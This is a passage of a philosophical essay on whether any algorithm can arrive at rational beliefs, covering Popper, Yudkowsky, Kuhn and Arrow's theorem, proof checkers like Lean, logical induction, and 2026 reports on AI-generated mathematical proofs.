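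Temple's first problem, that the series never ends, is harder to dismiss. If each claim and the one before it logically imply each other, all the claims have the same probability, but the chain doesn't determine what that probability is. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find the same difficulty in chains whose links quickly get very close to logical implication. Their calculation doesn't need a probability for the earliest ancestor, but it does need the figures 0.99 and 0.04, which they treat as laboratory results. A Popperian would ask for a justification of those results, which the mathematics can't provide.

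### Reliable sources and fallible foundations

Another reply is that people don't need to justify their sources. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to prove that the process is reliable. A child with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a dog in the garden without knowing anything about optics. This stops the regress because the justification depends on how well the child's eyes work, not on a further argument.

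The usual Popperian answer is that someone still has to find out which processes are reliable. In his Nautilus essay *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), David Deutsch argues that people have no infallible way to identify what is infallible, or even what is probable. He grants that a physician knows more about an illness than a passing hobo. But he thinks the patient should ask whether the proposed treatment has survived serious attempts to find flaws in it, rather than which of the two people is more likely to be right. If the physician has overlooked an unusual feature of the case, her greater general knowledge is no reason to defer to her.

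Deutsch is right that expertise does not excuse a physician from answering a specific objection. But most patients can't examine the trials themselves. They have to rely on physicians, journals or regulators to tell them whether a treatment has survived criticism, and some of these sources are more reliable than others. It is also odd for a fallibilist to object that nobody can be infallibly right about a probability. A reliabilist can agree and say that estimates of reliability are as fallible as everything else.

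People can also test such estimates. A driver who doubts her fuel gauge can compare the reading with the amount of fuel it takes to fill the tank. The pump may be faulty as well, but she can check it against another pump. None of these checks is final, but together they could show that one gauge is much more accurate than another. Reliabilism therefore neither supplies nor needs the guarantee that Popper ruled out.

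Foundations can also be fallible. Someone may start from the belief that there is a cup on the table, give no reason for it, and still abandon that belief on discovering that the cup is a hologram. Popper's argument against ultimate sources does not apply to such a starting point, because nobody is treating it as beyond criticism. A sceptic can still object that it is arbitrary to stop giving reasons there.

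Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that, in a long chain of reasons, people can stop when another reason would make too little difference to matter. In Barbara's family, whether an ancestor 100 steps back had the trait changes the result by only about 0.6 percentage points. But most arguments people give are short, and after three steps the difference is still about 86 percentage points. It shrinks faster if each claim depends less on the next. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 in place of 0.99 and 0.04, it is only about 1 percentage point after five steps. The answer therefore works best where each reason gives only weak support, and it helps least with a short argument that depends entirely on its last premise.

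### Yudkowsky's loop

Yudkowsky considers the same regress in his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks why anyone should trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. Justifying it by its past success raises Hume's problem of induction.

He uses an urn of red and white balls to show why Bayes' rule can't settle the matter. Of the first nine balls drawn, three are red. Someone who thinks each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, with every value equally likely at the start, should give the next ball a 4 in 11 chance of being red. Someone who thinks the urn began with ten balls of each colour should say 7 in 11, because seven of the remaining eleven balls are red. Both follow the rule correctly. There could also be minds that expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. If asked why they keep reasoning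 in a way that always fails, they would answer that its past failures are a reason to expect it to work next time.

Yudkowsky's solution is to keep examining every principle, including Occam's razor and the trustworthiness of his own brain, while accepting that he must use his present brain to do it. Even if he handed the job to a computer program, he would be relying on his own judgment in deciding to trust it. He admits that this is a loop, but denies that it is as bad as believing a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and then gives a false mass for the helium atom. Nothing connects the paper with real helium atoms, whereas natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience, which helps explain how a brain could become roughly right about the world.

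This reasoning is circular, because people learned about natural selection by using their brains and assuming that the past is a guide. A mind that assumed the opposite could also meet its own standards. Yudkowsky thinks common sense can tell good circular reasoning from bad, but he gives no test that such a mind would have to accept, so his method cannot guarantee rational beliefs. Its advantage is that people who use it can discover that one of their principles works badly and replace it, which they could not do if they had declared the principle beyond question.

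In practice, this is close to Popper's advice to modify the knowledge one already has and exempt nothing from criticism. The two disagree about what the examination achieves, since Yudkowsky writes that everything needs justification, even if the justification eventually loops, and Popper thinks that nothing does. But neither claims that a mind can check its methods from outside itself.

### Whether some sources are better than others

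Popper still thought some sources were better than others. In the same section where he denies that any source has authority, he writes that certain papers in the *Physical Review* may have "more authority" on a problem in physics than an article in *The Times*. The two uses of "authority" are compatible if the first means having the final word and the second means deserving more attention. Popper also judges the reliability of eyewitnesses, reporting that those who see sudden, exciting events often make scores of mistakes.

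Some sources can be better than others even if none has authority. If a journal is right about physics far more often than a newspaper, a reader has good reason to choose the journal, even though publication there doesn't make a claim true. A Popperian who dislikes talk of good reasons could instead conjecture that the journal is more reliable, test that conjecture against the two publications' records, and choose the journal for as long as the conjecture survives.

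Popper's argument thus supports claim (1), but it doesn't show that an AI could not be a better source than a person. His last thesis leads him to remark that "in our infinite ignorance we are all equal", but he grants in the same sentence that people differ widely in the little they do know. So an AI could share our infinite ignorance and still know much more than we do.

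## Criticism in place of justification, and whether it can be a procedure

Even if nothing justifies a belief, people still have to choose between ideas. Temple's opening post in *Popperian Decision making* sets out a five-step method for doing so.

### The five steps

1. *Propose.* Anyone may suggest any idea, and it doesn't matter where the idea came from.
2. *Criticise.* Anyone may criticise any idea. Being hard to understand already counts as a fault.
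3. *Reject.* Drop every idea that someone has criticised, but only that exact idea. A version with even one difference counts as new.
4. *Act on a sole survivor.* If exactly one idea remains, and nobody wants to go back to the earlier steps, use it.
5. *Otherwise, lower the ambition.* If several ideas survive, reject them all, because a good enough idea would have come with an explanation of what is wrong with its rivals. If none survive, think of more, and aim for something more modest each time.

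Suppose a couple expect guests for dinner in an hour and their oven has just broken. They consider going to a restaurant, ordering a takeaway or boiling some pasta. But the restaurant is full, the takeaway needs ninety minutes on a Saturday, and one guest can't eat wheat, so they reject all three ideas. Since step 3 removes only the exact idea that was criticised, they can replace the pasta with rice and propose a risotto. If neither of them objects, they have reached step 4 and can start cooking.

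Suppose one of them also suggests a vegetable curry, and they can't find anything wrong with that either. Both ideas have survived, but neither comes with a reason to reject the other, so both fail under step 5. The couple try something less ambitious: "We need to cook something, so we will make whichever dish we thought of first." The criticism that ruled out the risotto doesn't apply to this idea, because it doesn't imply that risotto is better than curry. It is the only idea that survives, so they make risotto. If they had got stuck again, Temple would have advised them to do the first thing that came to mind, or to do nothing if that was no worse.

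Step 5 is meant to produce a decision, which may be poor. Temple accepts this because an answer needed now can't be better than what people already know or can learn in the time available. He thinks progress towards the truth comes from the first three steps, in which people find and remove mistakes.

The method does not weigh faults by how serious they are. The couple reject both a takeaway that would arrive ten minutes late and one that would poison the guests, because each has a fault. They can bring back the late one by proposing to order it and eat ten minutes late, which is a new idea that already accounts for the delay. Then they only have to ask whether anyone objects to eating late, not how much lateness counts against good food. This is ingenious, but someone still has to judge whether an objection is any good.

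### Two programs with bad taste

A commenter called Yvain thought the method leaves everything important unexplained in the words "criticize the idea". He imagined two computer programs, one that rejects any idea that does not contain the letter *e* exactly five times and another that rejects any idea that is not on blue paper. The programs could follow Temple's steps faithfully and would settle on the first idea that passed both tests, even if it was "Serve bleach before six" written on blue paper.

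Yvain concluded that the method finds good ideas only if the people using it already criticise well. Whatever makes them good critics is then the real theory of knowledge, and the five steps don't describe it.

Temple answered such objections by saying that people should guess at standards of criticism, or start with the ones their culture gives them, and improve them by further criticism. If a standard leads to an absurd conclusion about gardening, someone who knows about gardening can use that knowledge to criticize the standard. This describes well how people correct their standards, but it doesn't help Yvain's programs, because they would evaluate a proposal to stop counting letters by counting its letters. Temple admitted that he had no proof either way about whether a mind could get permanently stuck. He thought the question hardly mattered for people, whose standards have already allowed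 science to progress, but he granted that it matters to anyone building an AI.

Temple was also relying on standards he had not stated. In *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, he said that Popper's philosophy would take hundreds of posts to explain, and a reader asked whether that was a criticism of it and therefore a reason to reject it. Temple asked in reply what was wrong with needing so many. He added that he was mostly happy with common-sense standards, which he thought the reader understood but which are "hard to explain in words". Yvain's complaint was that the outcome depends entirely on these standards.

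### Bad criticisms and missing burdens

A commenter called Khoth tested the method on itself by saying that Temple's idea was not good enough and that he should come up with a new one. Temple rejected this criticism as generic, because it would apply equally to every idea and identified nothing to improve. Khoth answered that it wouldn't apply to pictures of cute cats, and that he could keep inventing silly replies indefinitely. If an idea stands as long as someone has countered every criticism of it, and even a bad counter-criticism counts, the method can't separate good criticisms from bad ones.

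Temple's requirement that criticisms engage with the substance of an idea would exclude many silly replies. His own fifth step may not meet it, though, because it uses one stock criticism against every idea that remains tied. He could reply that this criticism points to something people can improve, namely the missing argument against the idea's rivals. But deciding whether a criticism engages with an idea's substance takes judgement, so the requirement doesn't remove the need for good critics.

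Someone else objected that criticism in ordinary language can go on forever. Wittgenstein criticised Popper, Popper's supporters answered, and the exchange has never ended. Temple replied that people do settle many disputes if they patiently sort through the arguments. Requiring everyone to accept one conception of reason wouldn't help, he said, because people could reject its premises. He added that Popper's approach helps people who want to learn, and that no set of rules will make someone learn who is trying not to. That seems right about people. But an algorithm, as defined earlier, has to work without further judgement, so Temple was conceding that his five steps are not an algorithm.

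The thread's objection about the burden of proof was that whoever makes a conjecture first leaves everyone else to refute it. Someone could then claim that Barack Obama is an alien and wait for a disproof. Temple answered that Popper's philosophy has no burden of proof. When another participant asked him to show that people who follow Popper do better than others, he replied, "I can conjecture it. Got a criticism?" The participant pointed out that one could just as well conjecture that redheads do better.

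Temple had a better reply available in *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, where he says that being arbitrary is itself a criticism. The alien theory is arbitrary because its supporter could replace the alien with a robot or a ghost and lose nothing. This objection concerns the theory's content, so a Popperian can make it without asking for a justification. The conjecture about Popperians is harder to defend in this way. Temple maintained that large parts of philosophy can't be judged by experiment, and that followers of different philosophies differ in too many other ways for a rigorous comparison. That may excuse the lack of evidence, but it isn't a reason to expect better results from the method.

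### A sketch of a Popperian AI

Temple thought an AI would need three parts, and he said most about the conjecture generator. He saw that generating conjectures at random, though possible in principle, would be far too slow. For example, "Serve rice before six" has 21 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^30 strings of that length, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need more than 30 trillion years to try them all.

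Temple's main shortcut was to make small random changes to old conjectures, as evolution does with genes, though he didn't know how small the changes should be. He also wanted to use known criticisms as filters, so that the program would not generate ideas it could already refute. For example, if several proposals have failed because a guest can't eat wheat, the program could stop proposing dishes that contain wheat.

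A filter can also block the idea that would have shown the filter to be mistaken. Temple therefore wanted the program to be able to switch off or change any filter, and he wanted no filter to block proposals for changing it. This would help with the program that counts letters, since its standard could no longer block its own replacement. But the criticism evaluator would still have to determine that the replacement was better, and Temple says almost nothing about how it would do that. He thought that people have all three parts built in and that the details make little difference to our lives, because every mind of this kind can create the same knowledge, but a programmer would still have to specify those details.

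### What "no algorithm" can mean

Temple's sketch is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of claim (1), that no algorithm automatically arrives at rational beliefs. People use their brains to criticise ideas, sometimes very well. If brains are physical objects, and a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as necessary, then for any given person, some program criticises ideas as well as that person does. The program might be enormous and need a supply of random numbers, and perhaps nobody will ever write it, but it would still be a finite set of exact steps.

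Someone could deny that all of physics is computable, since that is a conjecture about the laws of nature, not a theorem. Temple can't easily argue this way, because he accepted that an AI might work on Popperian lines. He can therefore only mean that no algorithm *guarantees* rational beliefs. People have no such guarantee either, so on this reading claim (1) applies to people as well as programs.

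Popper's remarks about method fit this reading. His 1956 talk on the non-existence of scientific method became a preface to one of his books. As *Popper on scientific method* (2011) quotes it, he used to begin his lectures by telling students that "scientific method does not exist". He added that he ought to know, because he had for a time been the only professor of the subject in the British Commonwealth.

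The joke has a serious basis. In his 1982 introduction to the same book, *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), Popper lists twenty cases in which a refutation led to a new theory. He stresses that the refutations only created new problems, and that people produced the theories by solving those problems creatively. He also thinks, as Temple told the forum, that a refutation can be mistaken, and he adds that scientists often take time to accept one. Albert Michelson began experiments in 1881 to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and physicists took years to begin to agree on their importance. Popper therefore offers no recipe that is certain to produce a good theory or eliminate a bad one. He describes his methodology as perhaps partly "a normative proposal", meaning advice about how to proceed.

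This leaves open whether a program could follow the advice well. Its evaluator would need a way to handle theories that all have faults, as nearly all theories do. Both critics and admirers of Popper have asked whether a neutral rule for this is possible.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that criticism could not be a procedure. In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he gives five standard criteria for a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in leading to new discoveries. Kuhn agrees that scientists share these criteria and that they are essential, but they are imprecise and often conflict.

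The choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy shows both problems. Accuracy didn't settle it, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stands still. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in that he needed one circle per planet, against Ptolemy's two, to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system.

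Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favor different theories on different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights that chemists measured in reactions, which they had hardly tried to do with the older phlogiston theory. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

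Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories. He meant that there are too many acceptable algorithms. Two scientists can choose different theories on the same evidence because one gives more weight to accuracy and the other to simplicity, and neither is irrational. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) points out that Kuhn's conclusion could also mean the opposite, that no algorithm is acceptable because every possible rule breaks some minimal requirement of rationality. Okasha shows how a theorem from economics seems to support this more alarming conclusion.

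### Criteria as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the theorem in 1951 about voting. Okasha's idea is to treat each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Suppose scientists are comparing theories A, B and C by three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

An obvious rule is to prefer whichever theory does better on most criteria, but this can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose theories A, B and C are compared on simplicity, accuracy and scope. If A beats B on simplicity and scope, B beats C on simplicity and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and scope, then the rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

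Awarding points avoids the circle. If a theory gets two points for coming first on a criterion and one for coming second, all three theories tie on three points. But if new results then move C to the bottom on accuracy and scope, A moves ahead of B, five points to four, even though A and B keep the same order relative to each other on every criterion.

A third rule is to rank theories by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. This gives the order B, C, A, but it relies too heavily on the data. Measurements contain errors, and a complicated theory can fit the errors along with the facts, which makes its predictions worse. Scientists would also have to decide which criterion breaks ties first.

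Each of these rules breaks one of four conditions that Arrow thought any reasonable rule should meet. Stated for theories, they are:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule produces an overall ranking however the theories compare on the criteria.
- *Weak Pareto.* A theory that is better than another on every criterion is better overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.
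- *Non-dictatorship.* No single criterion always overrides the rest.

Majority rule breaks the first condition, a points system breaks the third, and deciding by accuracy alone breaks the fourth. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all four. Majority rule does meet them when there are only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's examples, but scientists often have more to choose from. For example, if two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

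### The escape through measurement

Okasha doesn't conclude that rational science is impossible. He adapts a solution that the economist Amartya Sen proposed for voting, which is to use more information. A ranking shows that A is simpler than B, but not whether it is slightly or vastly simpler. Suppose scientists can give each theory scores, which here produce the same three rankings as before:

| Theory | Simplicity | Accuracy | Scope | Sum | Product |
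|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 216 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 270 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 35 |

Adding the scores puts B first, then A, then C, with no circle. But adding makes sense only if a point of simplicity is worth as much as a point of accuracy. If the scientists had measured simplicity on a scale twice as long, A would beat B by 28 to 26. So besides scores, people need some way to compare one criterion with another.

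They may need less than a common scale. If every criterion has a true zero and no negative values, percentage comparisons are enough, such as that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate. Multiplying each theory's scores is one rule that uses only this information. Doubling every simplicity score doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged.

Bayes' rule has the same form, and Okasha gives it as one example of the escape. It ranks hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. In the mammogram example, cancer fits the positive result better, but its prior is so low that "no cancer" ranks higher. Temple's evaluator lacks this kind of exact rule for weighing two conflicting criteria. However, someone must still supply the priors, and Popperians reject Bayes' rule as a way of judging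 theories.

Another rule squares the simplicity score before multiplying, which gives simplicity more weight and puts A ahead of B by 1,944 to 1,620. Arrow's conditions don't favour either rule. Okasha accepts that escaping Arrow's theorem brings back Kuhn's problem, with many acceptable algorithms and no agreed way to choose among them.

It is also unclear how often scientists can make the measurements. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable numbers (a straight line has two, a parabola three), but nobody has a comparable way to measure how fruitful a theory is. Partly for this reason, Jacob Stegenga finds the escape unconvincing in a 2015 reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. Okasha (2015) answers in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that he claimed only that it works in some cases. More recent proposals, such as the one in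 Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026), use grades as a middle ground between rankings and full measurements.

### Morreau's reply

The philosopher Michael Morreau argues that Arrow's impossibility theorem does not apply to choosing between theories. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings. That is reasonable for voters, who might have had any preferences, but a theory's simplicity depends only on what the theory says, so no experiment could change which of two theories is simpler. Accuracy does vary with the data, but only within limits. For example, a parabola can always fit a set of points at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a special case of a parabola.

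Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, works this out in a small artificial model of science with seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit with the data. There are 47,293 ways to rank the seven theories if ties are allowed, so Arrow's condition would require a rule to handle more than two billion pairs of rankings. In the model, at most 511 of these pairs can occur, and Arrow's theorem doesn't show that a rule must fail when it has to handle so few. Okasha grants that the point about simplicity seems right at first sight, but questions what it implies for the rationality of theory choice.

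Morreau's argument removes the proof that every rule fails, but a particular rule may still fail. Majority rule, for example, would produce a cycle whenever A, B and C compared as in the first table. Morreau also proves a related theorem that doesn't need Arrow's first condition. It applies to neutral rules, which treat any two pairs of theories alike if the pairs compare alike on every criterion. If the theories under consideration are varied enough that each possible pattern of rankings appears among some three of them, no neutral rule that uses only rankings can satisfy both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. He constructs such a case with twelve theories, but leaves open whether real science contains any.

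This second theorem may matter more to someone building Temple's evaluator. A program that judges ideas about everything from dinner to physics will probably encounter many different patterns. If it uses only rankings, it may have to weight the criteria differently in different subjects. Morreau sees nothing unscientific in that, since simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology. But the programmer or the program then has to find the right weights for each subject, and those weights will be as open to criticism as any other guess.

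People who choose between theories have the same problem. Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that works from rankings, whether a scientist or a computer follows it, and the scientists Kuhn described disagree about how much weight to give each criterion. A program could still use better weights than a person, and people could check this by comparing how well the theories each chose predict later results. In mathematics, a program can sometimes do without weights, because one invalid step is enough to reject a proof, however simple or fruitful it may be.

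## Mathematics, where a machine can check truth

Temple's sketch of an AI had no exact method for evaluating criticisms, but mathematics has one. A proof checker is a program that rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. Mathematics is therefore the hardest case for claim (1), that no algorithm automatically arrives at rational beliefs.

### A short proof and its guarantee

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof checker that started in 2013. Its creator, de Moura (2025), introduces it with a small theorem about odd numbers, and a theorem like this is enough to show how a checker works.

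Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Squaring it gives

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so n² is also twice a whole number plus one. In Lean, the proof is a piece of code that takes k and returns a number m, here 2k² + 2k, along with a derivation of n² = 2m + 1. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each line of the derivation follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier lines. If the author had written 2k² + k by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. When k is 1, for example, n² is 9, but 2m + 1 would be only 7.

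If the kernel is correct, every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms, whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a random text generator. An AI may make all the new mistakes that Temple predicted in claim (3), but a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof that results. On the ladder of guarantees, a checker is right if its stated assumptions hold, and it needs unusually few of them.

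The kernel may have faults. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This protects against errors in the same way as having three computers check a proof, and has the same weakness, because programmers working from one description of the rules could all misread it.

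### Always right or always answering

A machine could check every possible text, shortest first, and stop when it found a valid proof of a given statement or of its denial. This would be hopelessly slow, like Temple's random conjectures, but if the axioms were true, the machine would never give a wrong answer. However, results by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936 imply that it would sometimes give no answer, and that any machine that always answered would sometimes be wrong.

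Here is a simplified version of Turing's argument. Suppose that a program A correctly returns "true" or "false" for every statement of arithmetic. Statements about what a program will print can be translated into arithmetic by using numbers to stand for the program's text and memory. So someone can write a second program, D, that runs A on the statement that D will print "yes". D then prints "no" if A returns "true", and "yes" if A returns "false". Either way A is wrong, so no such program can exist.

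The searching machine must therefore run forever on some statements, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. More axioms would settle some of these statements, but the same argument applies to any longer list that a machine can generate. So a machine that is always right about arithmetic must leave some statements undecided. A machine could avoid this by answering "true" to everything, but it would often be wrong.

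Some philosophers have thought that people escape this limit. Suppose D runs the searching machine on its question. If the machine found a proof or a disproof, D would do the opposite, and the axioms would be inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, the search never ends and D prints nothing. A person can follow this reasoning and conclude that D will not print "yes", a conclusion the machine can never reach.

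But the person has assumed that the axioms are consistent. A machine given that assumption as an extra axiom could reach the same conclusion, though a new program would then defeat the improved machine. The person would have to judge whether the longer list of axioms is also consistent, and has no infallible way to do so. Gödel's and Turing's results therefore support claim (1) for arithmetic as a whole, but they give people no advantage over machines.

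The example also leads to Gödel's second theorem, that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. If they could, they would also prove that D never prints "yes", and the search would end after all.

### Definitions, axioms and translations

A proof checker doesn't test whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone mistakenly defines an odd number as n = 2k. Lean would then accept a shorter proof that the square of an odd number is odd, since n² = 2(2k²). The proof is valid, but it is about even numbers.

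A checker also does not test whether the axioms are true. If they contradicted each other, it would accept a proof of any statement. A Popperian can treat the axioms as guesses that have survived much criticism, and nothing in Lean conflicts with that view.

AI has made another gap more important, because an AI system that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translates it into Lean may produce a translation that doesn't match the original. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT produced code with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, even though the proof the user had asked it to translate was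 wrong.

They found more serious mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about these equations, with a paper and a Lean proof. To control one function and its derivatives, the paper uses bounds on four additional derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review because the code doesn't verify it. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

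### A market in unproved statements

Mathematicians also hold opinions about statements that nobody has proved or refuted. A checker can't help with these, and ordinary probability theory doesn't help much. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit. This is the demand for full confidence in every logical truth that Christensen found irrational.

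Their alternative, logical induction, is a computable method that gives every statement a probability and revises it over time. They describe it as a market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow process of deduction keeps adding theorems to a list of those already proved. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares. A trader counts as efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days that have passed.

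The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose two statements can't both be true, and the market prices each at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1. If the market kept making this mistake with new pairs of statements, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

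The criterion also rules out persistent statistical errors. Suppose that 7 makes up a tenth of the digits of π and that no efficient program can predict where the 7s fall. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share for one digit after another and make an average of 20 cents on each. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents for later and later digits.

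Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce such prices. For any single trader, there are prices that its strategy treats as right, so it makes no trades at them. The program combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and sets prices that keep the supertrader from trading profitably in the long run.

Over time, the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and that of every refutable one approaches zero. The prices become coherent in the limit, and they can reflect a pattern long before deduction confirms it. For example, if a program only ever produces numbers within a certain range, the prices come to reflect this before the individual outputs are computed. This market is much closer to the general rule for rational belief that LessWrong's regulars wanted than anything in the 2011 threads. It is compatible with Turing's result because it gives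 no signal that a price has finished moving.

However, the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so the prices could be absurd for the first trillion days and still meet it. No program can work out, for every statement, how long to wait until its price is close to its final value. If one could, people could run the market until that day and answer "true" if the price was above 50 cents and "false" otherwise. D could then use this method to predict its own output and do the opposite, just as it did with A. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

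### The 722 manuscripts

The AI systems that now write mathematics produce arguments that may be wrong, and people or proof checkers then look for mistakes. These systems don't search through every possible text or run a market. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI said some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues.

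Errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

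Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate, because nobody has checked most of the manuscripts thoroughly. According to Infobae, only about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the unchecked proofs, especially if it showed how often the model confidently offered a bad proof.

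Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Nobody has verified OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, another number theorist says that the proof simplified his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

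A later result had a Lean proof from the start. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he did not release a paper.

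A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement was easier to check because Loeffler and Stoll had already formalized it for the library in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before anyone had a proof that might have tempted them to choose a convenient wording. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that the proof used no additional unproved assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

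Several independent checkers accepted the code. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. But if those proofs are meant to show that Lean's logic is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that they have to assume something that Lean's logic can't prove.

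Nobody could read 17 million lines, so confidence in the result depends far more on the checkers than on any person's judgement. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself. The Popperians on LessWrong, who valued explanations above predictions, could fairly say that a proof nobody understands explains very little, even if it leaves hardly any doubt that the theorem follows from the axioms. Mathematicians are now trying to turn the code into shorter arguments that specialists can follow.

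## The search for a universal learning machine

A proof checker can't test a forecast of rain, because neither rain nor sunshine follows logically from the evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap still hoped logic could determine how strongly evidence supports a forecast. From the 1940s until his death in 1970, he worked on a rule that would take any hypothesis and any evidence and return a numerical degree of confirmation. If he had succeeded, a machine could have followed the rule, and claim (1), that no algorithm automatically arrives at rational beliefs, would be much harder to defend.

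### Carnap's rule and Putnam's machine

Carnap's method assigns a probability to every possible series of observations before anyone has made any. The degree to which evidence confirms a prediction is then the probability of the evidence and the prediction together, divided by the probability of the evidence alone. This agrees with Bayes' rule, but the prior is supposed to come from requirements of rationality rather than the reasoner's personal opinion. Carnap thought this answered Hume, because people could justify their starting probabilities, though he admitted that the requirements would still leave some choice of prior.

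A simple rule of this kind goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose the observations are a series of digits, each of them 0 or 1. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next digit is a 1 as

(ones seen + 1) ÷ (digits seen + 2)

Three 1s among nine digits give 4/11, the same answer as in Yudkowsky's example of the urn with three red balls in nine draws.

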